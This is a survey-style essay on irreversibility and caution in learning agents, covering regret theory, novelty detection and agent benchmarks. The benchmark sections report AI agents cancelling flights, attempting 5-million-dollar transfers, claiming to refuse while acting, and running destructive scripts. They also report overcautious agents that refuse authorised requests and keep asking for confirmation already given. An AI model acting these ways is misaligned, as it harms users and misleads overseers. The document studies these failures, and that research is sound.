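Many learning algorithms come with a proof that their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Most of these proofs offer no protection against ruin, because they assume it is impossible. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that when nothing resets the agent, such proofs need extra assumptions about the environment. A common one is that the agent can reach any situation from any other, which makes every mistake recoverable.

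Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming a world without traps is more dangerous than most simplifications researchers make to prove results, because a program designed for such a world may fail catastrophically in one that has traps. A program designed for one kind of random noise, by contrast, will often do only slightly worse with another. Exploration is also essential to the guarantee that regret per round vanishes. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm with this guarantee must start new bouts of exploration forever.

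Other proofs allow traps but measure regret from the agent's current state. In the 100-round problem, an agent stuck with a bad option earns 0 in each of the last 99 rounds, but those rounds add nothing to its regret because 0 is the most it could still earn. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell counts as a success by this standard. Asymptotic optimality is an equally lenient standard, yet it still leads the agent to destruction or incapacity.

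In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe a case in which starting with one particular option makes the agent lose 1 in every later round, whatever it does, while starting with any other option leads to no losses. Standard regret compares the agent's choice in each round with another choice made after the same history. After a bad start every choice loses 1, so standard regret is zero. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the agent's losses with what it would have lost by using another option from the beginning. Over 100 rounds, policy regret after a bad start is 99.

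No rule can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent has to start with some option, and for any rule there is an environment that penalizes an option the rule might start with.

### What refusing costs

Refusing to try something can be permanent too. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most business investments are largely irreversible, but firms can delay them. A firm can't get back what it spent on a factory, but it can wait for news about prices and costs before it builds.

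Suppose that in the 100-round problem without a way back, other people's results will show after ten rounds whether the new option is good. An agent that waits earns 6 in those ten rounds and then either 90 or 54, for an average total of 78, compared with 50 for trying at once and 60 for never trying. But if the offer expires after the first round, waiting amounts to refusing. The agent gets 60, and if the option was good, it has permanently missed out on another 40.

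Caution isn't always right, even when a choice can't be undone. If the option has a 70 per cent chance of being good and the offer is about to expire, accepting yields 70 on average, and a pessimist who refuses gives up 10. An agent gives up the most by refusing when the offer will expire but anyone who accepts can still leave. For example, a patient offered a place in a drug trial can usually withdraw at any time, but may not be able to join later. With the original even odds, refusing an offer like that gives up 19.7 on average.

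Environmental damage and the cost of preventing it can both be permanent. The economist Charles Sims notes that irreversible damage is a reason for stricter protection than would otherwise be best, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for weaker protection. The effect of sunk costs and inflexibility is often larger, though Sims re-examines this result for damage with a tipping point.

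### Mistakes that take time to undo

Many real mistakes can be undone, but only with some loss. Suppose a bad option traps the agent for k rounds before it can return to the familiar one. Trying then yields 80 − 0.3k on average, which is 79.7 when k is 1 and 50 when k is 100. Trying is better than staying with the familiar option if the agent can return within 66 rounds. It can also be better when some of the damage is permanent. If one try of a bad option permanently cut the familiar option's payoff from 0.6 to 0.3, trying would still average about 65.

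Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, show that after a mistake an agent needs to be able to get back to good payoffs fast enough, but doesn't need to be able to restore the exact situation it was in before. Roughly, if the payoff lost while recovering from k bad choices always grows more slowly than k, some rule will eventually achieve the best possible average payoff in every environment on a given list, even an infinite one.

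If recovery is slower than this, there may be no such rule, even if every mistake can be undone. In Ryabko and Hutter's example, a steady option always pays 1. In one world, the alternative never pays. In each of the others, it pays 2, but only if the agent has used the steady option a certain number of times, which it doesn't know, and has then chosen the alternative more times in a row than it has ever chosen the steady option. An agent that has used the steady option 1,000 times must go about 1,000 rounds without pay to test the alternative. Because it doesn't know the required number, it can never stop testing. If the alternative is worthless, these tests repeatedly pull the agent's average down to 1/2 or less.

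Arora and colleagues also have a positive result for environments where losses depend only on the agent's last m choices. The agent can repeat each choice for a batch of rounds and learn from the average loss. In a bandit problem, its policy regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(2/3), even if it doesn't know m.

Software engineers have begun to grade actions by how well someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that need no undoing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that an agent can compensate for only with some loss, and permanent ones. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels for the actions of AI agents. For exact restoration, they require a complete record of the earlier state, the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a saved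 copy of a file can erase what a colleague has written since. Their draft labels put 203 of 536 software tools above the lowest level, with 115 at the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders, and 88 in between.

### What the agent would need to know

An agent needs to know how long it would take to get back from a bad option, how much of its old payoff would remain, and whether the option will still be available later to tell which case it is in. Its own experience is a poor source for any of this, because the direct way to find out whether it can get back from an option is to try it.

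An agent pushing on a door may not know whether the door is locked or opens with some small, unknown probability at each push. Even after 1,000 failed pushes, it can't tell a locked door from one that opens once in 10,000 tries. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) prove that when an agent doesn't know whether it can reach a better place, no rule can both learn reasonably fast whenever it can and keep regret down to logarithmic growth when it can't. In their simulated taxi task, 100 of the 500 states were unreachable. An agent running a standard optimistic program kept trying to reach them, and its regret grew in proportion to time.

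It also helps the agent to know how bad a position can be. Zamir and colleagues measure this by h, the largest difference in total reward between two starting points. An agent that knows h can keep the part of its regret that dominates early on proportional to h, but they prove that if the agent doesn't know h, no rule can keep that part from growing with the square of h.

A Bayesian agent can assign a probability q to being able to undo its choice. In the 100-round problem, trying the new option yields 50 + 29.7q on average, so the agent should try it if q is above about 0.34. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior in effect sets q close to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen argue more generally that an agent needs additional assumptions to tell opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment.

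An agent can also learn to estimate reversibility from experience with other options. *POLAR* (2026) reviews several methods for this, which treat reversibility as a matter of degree. For an untried option, such estimates depend on its resemblance to options the agent has tried. People find it hard to agree on these estimates even when they have a description to read. In *Can You Undo It?*, one author reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 labels stayed the same, and 67 moved to a higher level. The disagreement was partly about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

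It can be worth asking whether a choice can be undone even when nobody knows whether the option is good. A pharmacologist, for example, may have no idea whether the third migraine drug relieves headaches but may know how quickly the body gets rid of it. If q is one half, the agent does best by trying the option, and averages about 65. If someone can tell it for free whether the choice can be undone, it tries the option only when it can be, and its average rises to about 70.

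## Whether AI agents recognise new situations and hold back

A cautious rule changes what an agent does only if the agent can detect that its situation is new and has something safe to do in response. The theorems on pessimism and on asking for help assume both. Plaut and colleagues' agent, for example, has a correct measure of distance from past situations and a mentor who always answers. An agent built from a neural network has to detect new situations using a system trained on familiar data, and it may have nobody to ask.

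### What a network does far from its training data

Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the examples, but does little to constrain its outputs elsewhere. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small networks that learned y = x² from values of x between −3 and 3. They are almost exact inside that range, but outside it a network made of ReLU units, a common type built from straight-line pieces, continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. Above x = 3 it predicts about 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. If such a network had learned that larger doses of a drug work better, its estimate of the benefit would keep rising even at lethal doses.

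Networks that take images or text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that outputs tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, such as the average of the training answers. Kang and colleagues argue that a trained network responds strongly to the few combinations of features that mattered in training. An unfamiliar input matches these poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on fixed terms that the network adds regardless of the input.

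When an agent can't tell which option is right, its default value for each option is the average reward it expects. In one test, a network predicted the reward for giving a picture each of ten labels, and for abstaining. A right label earned 1, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A label chosen blindly is right one time in ten, so it is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. An agent that falls back on these averages will abstain, and this agent abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the pictures. An ordinary classifier, which had learned only to name the right label, almost never abstained. If a wrong label had lost only 0.1, a blind guess would have been worth 0.01, and the reward-predicting agent should have gone on guessing.

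This drift is only a tendency. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimated people's ages gave higher and higher ages instead of settling near the average. It may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. The drift also didn't appear in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' digit experiment. The ordinary network hardly ever asked for help with the pictures of clothes, even though asking earned a higher reward than a blind guess would have on average.

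Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. They proved that without it, some training data will make the expected output of an infinitely wide network grow without limit. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded however far the input is from the data. Their experiments on small, finite networks were consistent with these results.

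A bounded output can still be badly wrong. *Exactness at Inference* suggests that a constant output may be more dangerous than an absurd one, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion. That seems right when a person reads the output, but for an agent the danger depends on which option the constant leads it to choose.

Developers can influence whether a model holds back when a question is unfamiliar. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, further trained the language model Llama 2 7B on quiz questions. In one version, the training answer was "I don't know" for every question on which the model's knowledge was poor. The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. In another version, the researchers used the same number of "I don't know" answers without matching them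 to the model's knowledge, and unfamiliarity made no difference to how often the model gave that answer.

Changing the reward for abstaining had a similar effect. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the reward was 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess had an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, but abstained when it was 0.

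### Detecting that an input is new

An agent may have no signal that it has fallen back on a default value. Engineers therefore add detectors. Most measure either how uncertain a network is about its answer or how far its internal features are from those it produced in training.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither low confidence nor unusual internal features is the same as an input being new. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because it never had to learn the features that distinguish aeroplanes. They also trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on internal features ranked a random dog as stranger than a random picture from the familiar classes only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per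 cent by chance.

A novelty detector that relies on a network's uncertainty can reject familiar pictures and accept unfamiliar ones. When a familiar kind of picture shows two objects, for example, the network is unsure which to name. Li and colleagues tested detectors on 14 image models, setting them to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. The detectors based on uncertainty also accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures.

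One obvious way to detect novelty is to train several networks, or a Bayesian equivalent, and treat their disagreement as a sign of it. This helps less than one might hope, because the networks agree more as familiar data accumulate, and they can come to agree about unfamiliar inputs too. This may be why Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent was more cautious after training on 10 per cent of the digits than after training on all of them.

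Another fix is to add a category for "something else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans correctly but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Larger models do better. The largest was trained on internet-scale data, but on one hard test no detector using its features could have brought the error down to 5 per cent.

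*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method can always learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, even when the two kinds never overlap. This fits the doctor's difficulty with the six-year-old, because adult records alone could not show that age matters.

A detector can also correctly flag an input as unusual when the difference doesn't matter. The first left-handed migraine patient in the doctor's records is statistically unusual, but the first drug will probably work as well for that patient as for others. A patient who takes a medicine that interacts with the drug may look ordinary in the same records. For autonomous vehicles and similar systems, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes inputs outside the domain that the designers intended, inputs inside it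 that the training data cover badly, and inputs on which the model errs because of how its designers built or trained it. A detector of unusual data could miss the third group entirely.

Designers often want a network to ignore novelty, so that a program that reads scans, for example, still works on images from a new hospital. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated pictures, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images fell by more than 10 per cent. A detector that could tell a harmless change from a serious one would help. But *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that standard detectors give heavily overlapping scores to very different kinds of change, so they can flag an input as odd without showing what is odd about it.

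### When one assumption stops holding

In a task with many steps, an agent can face a situation that looks normal even though something it relies on no longer works. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of novelty in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to build the test automatically. The model solved a task, searched its solution for unstated assumptions, such as that a certain folder accepts new files, and then changed the computer so that one of these assumptions failed. The instructions and the marking stayed the same, and the agents received no warning. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. This gave them 345 pairs of tasks from three collections.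 Seven models attempted every task five times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in the first collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |

In the other two collections, average success fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks in the table but lost to it by 12 on the changed ones. Because the researchers discarded changes that left the old solution working, the figures measure how well agents recover when the old solution fails, not how often changes in ordinary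 use would stop them.

When the instructions described the change, the models recovered an average of 72 per cent of the lost success. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of attempts, so the lost success was not simply due to failing to notice the change. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5 per cent, and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The models that adapted badly were more likely to repeat a familiar option that had just failed, despite having evidence that it no longer worked.

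Training can improve how well agents handle changed tasks. After ordinary training on terminal tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 56.9 per cent of the original tasks and 11.1 per cent of the changed ones. When half of its training tasks had changes of the same kind, it solved 59.8 per cent of the original tasks and 29.5 per cent of the changed ones. Also training it to state the purpose of each step, such as inspecting or revising, raised success on the changed tasks to 37.9 per cent. The gains were much smaller on a harder collection of tasks, where training with changed tasks but without stated purposes raised success from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

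In all of these tasks, the right response was to find another way. An agent that stopped and reported the problem would have failed just like one that ignored it, so the study can't show whether agents know when to hold back.

### Whether agents stop when they should

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents recognise when they should hold back. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings, such as travel booking and file management. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing recipient, two contradictory records or a tool that fails, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25 per cent.

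Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows the two best, the one with the strongest leaning towards action, and the average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

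If acting and holding back were unrelated skills, the average model would get about 0.806 × 0.591, or 48 per cent, of the pairs right. The actual figure is slightly lower, so models that could do a task were no more likely, and if anything slightly less likely, to recognise when they shouldn't. Models held back most reliably when they lacked a suitable tool and least reliably when the evidence conflicted.

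In about 60 per cent of the tasks where an agent should have held back, it did and told the user so. In another 18 per cent it held back without telling the user why, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. In 20 per cent it went ahead, and in just under another 3 per cent it went ahead but claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

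As in the terminal tasks, the agents that failed had often received a warning. When the warning appeared only during the task, 74 per cent of them had already received it in a tool's output. The agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They held back in 58.5 per cent of cases when the task would have changed something, such as by deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent when it only called for a report. If agents adjusted their caution to whether a mistake could be undone, the first figure should be clearly higher.

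In an earlier study, *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found agents even more inclined to proceed. They gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Some tasks had harmful contents that the instructions didn't mention, some were ambiguous, and others were contradictory or impossible. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one of them deletes everything. Agents often took the risk of choosing an untried script by its file name without looking inside.

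On average, the models set out to do the wrong thing in 80.8 per cent of tasks and completed it in 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of wrong intentions, at 63.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5 per cent. Two small models completed the wrong action in only about a fifth of tasks because they were less capable, not more cautious. Asking the agents to consider the context or to pause and reflect helped somewhat.

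These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until agents reliably did so. The tests also included no matching tasks in which the agent should have continued, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios with requirements that the user never states. For instance, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space but doesn't mention that some of them have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Here too, the selection of scenarios affects the score, because the test included only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Developers have released stronger models since all these tests, so current agents may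 do better.

### Why pressing on can be the rewarded choice

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an agent's errors usually last longer than a chatbot's. A reader can discard a wrong answer, but the effects of deleting a record or completing a payment remain after the conversation ends. Errors also build on one another. If an agent makes ten assumptions in a row and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. The agent usually keeps no record of what it assumed, so nobody has an obvious moment to intervene.

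They argue that developers nevertheless reward agents for going ahead. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, and companies track how many tasks an agent completes. Most benchmarks also reward going ahead. Suppose an agent must update one of three customer records and the user hasn't said which. It completes the task one time in three if it guesses, but scores nothing if it asks and the benchmark has nobody to answer. Some benchmarks give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

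This matches Kang and colleagues' quiz experiment, in which a model guessed when abstaining carried the same penalty as a wrong answer and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. It also suggests that better detectors alone won't produce caution, because an agent that recognises a new situation perfectly will still guess if its training rewarded guessing.

### What needless caution costs

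Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also measured the downside of holding back. They tested seven models on 144 simulated requests in personnel work and computer administration. In 120 of these, acting would have been hazardous because some information, confirmation or permission was missing. In the other 24, the user had supplied what was needed. They compared giving the models no safety instruction, giving them a written instruction to be careful, and having a separate program check each action before it happened. This program looks for missing information, verifies the state of the system, and has a second model judge whether the user gave permission.

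The first number in each cell is the percentage of hazardous requests on which the agent held back, and the second is the percentage of authorised requests it carried out.

| Model | No instruction | Written instruction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

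The effect of the written instruction varied by model. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorised requests without the instruction but only one with it. The model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Claude Opus 4.6 was reluctant even without the instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures when it received it.

Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how common hazards are and how much harm they do. For GPT-4o, the written instruction prevents 30 more hazardous actions per 100 hazardous requests but blocks 75 more authorised actions per 100 authorised requests. If one request in 100 is hazardous, the instruction is worthwhile only when a hazardous action does more than about 99 × 75/30, or 248, times as much harm as a needless refusal. Losing a company's main database would easily pass that threshold, but a wrong calendar entry would not. For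 Llama, the separate check becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 45. For GPT-4o, the check reduced both hazardous actions and needless refusals, so it involves no trade-off.

The check may do less well elsewhere, because its designers also wrote the test and built into the hazardous requests the same three kinds of gap that the check is designed to detect. Someone also has to specify in advance what each tool requires, which is manageable for a payroll system but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools. The check could miss a hazard that nobody thought to specify, and unforeseen hazards were a main reason for wanting cautious agents.

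### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is often harmless, but it can do harm partway through a task, and none of these tests allows for that. If an agent cancels a flight and then finds that it can't book another, stopping leaves the traveller stranded. The safe time to hold back is before cancelling. Similarly, a doctor who stops halfway through changing a patient's medicine may leave the patient with neither drug.

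In other cases, an agent may have no safe way to hold back. Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm whose camera is exposed to brighter light than in training, which causes the network controlling the arm to send it an extreme voltage. Limiting the output prevents this, but cutting the power could be just as bad if the arm is holding a heavy load above someone.

Doing nothing can also be unprecedented. If a clinic has always treated people in severe pain within an hour, leaving one untreated for longer would be a new event, even when described simply. A rule against causing new events would count against waiting as well as against an untried treatment.

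Learned caution has a related weakness, because the agent estimates the value of holding back from familiar situations, and that estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar ones, where the agent relies on it most. Kang and colleagues' picture-labelling agent fell back on abstaining because abstaining had always scored 0 in training, while a blind guess averaged −3.5. It applied both figures to pictures unlike any it had seen. Abstaining was worth 0 everywhere in that experiment, but an agent in real use can't count on that.

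### A test of caution where it pays

No existing test shows whether an agent is cautious only when caution helps. Singh and colleagues tested changes that agents should adapt to, and Liu and colleagues tested details that should make them stop. A combined test would use several versions of one familiar task. In the first, a harmless change would require a different method. In the second, acting would cause damage that the agent could undo, and in the third, damage that it couldn't. In the fourth, stopping would cause the damage. Agents that always act, always stop, or stop whenever anything is new would each do badly on some versions.

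The score should be the total loss over a realistic mix of these versions, with each mistake weighted by its severity. An agent would pass if it lost less than each of those three simple policies. As with GPT-4o, the mix matters because the same caution can be worthwhile when one request in ten is hazardous but wasteful when only one in 10,000 is. Researchers would also have to create the changes after the agent's training, since Li and colleagues' network learned to reject only things that resembled its examples.

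Such a test would have to be large. With 24 authorised requests, a measured rate of 75 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 55 to 88 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,000 hazardous tasks without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent lets through fewer than one hazard in 1,000.
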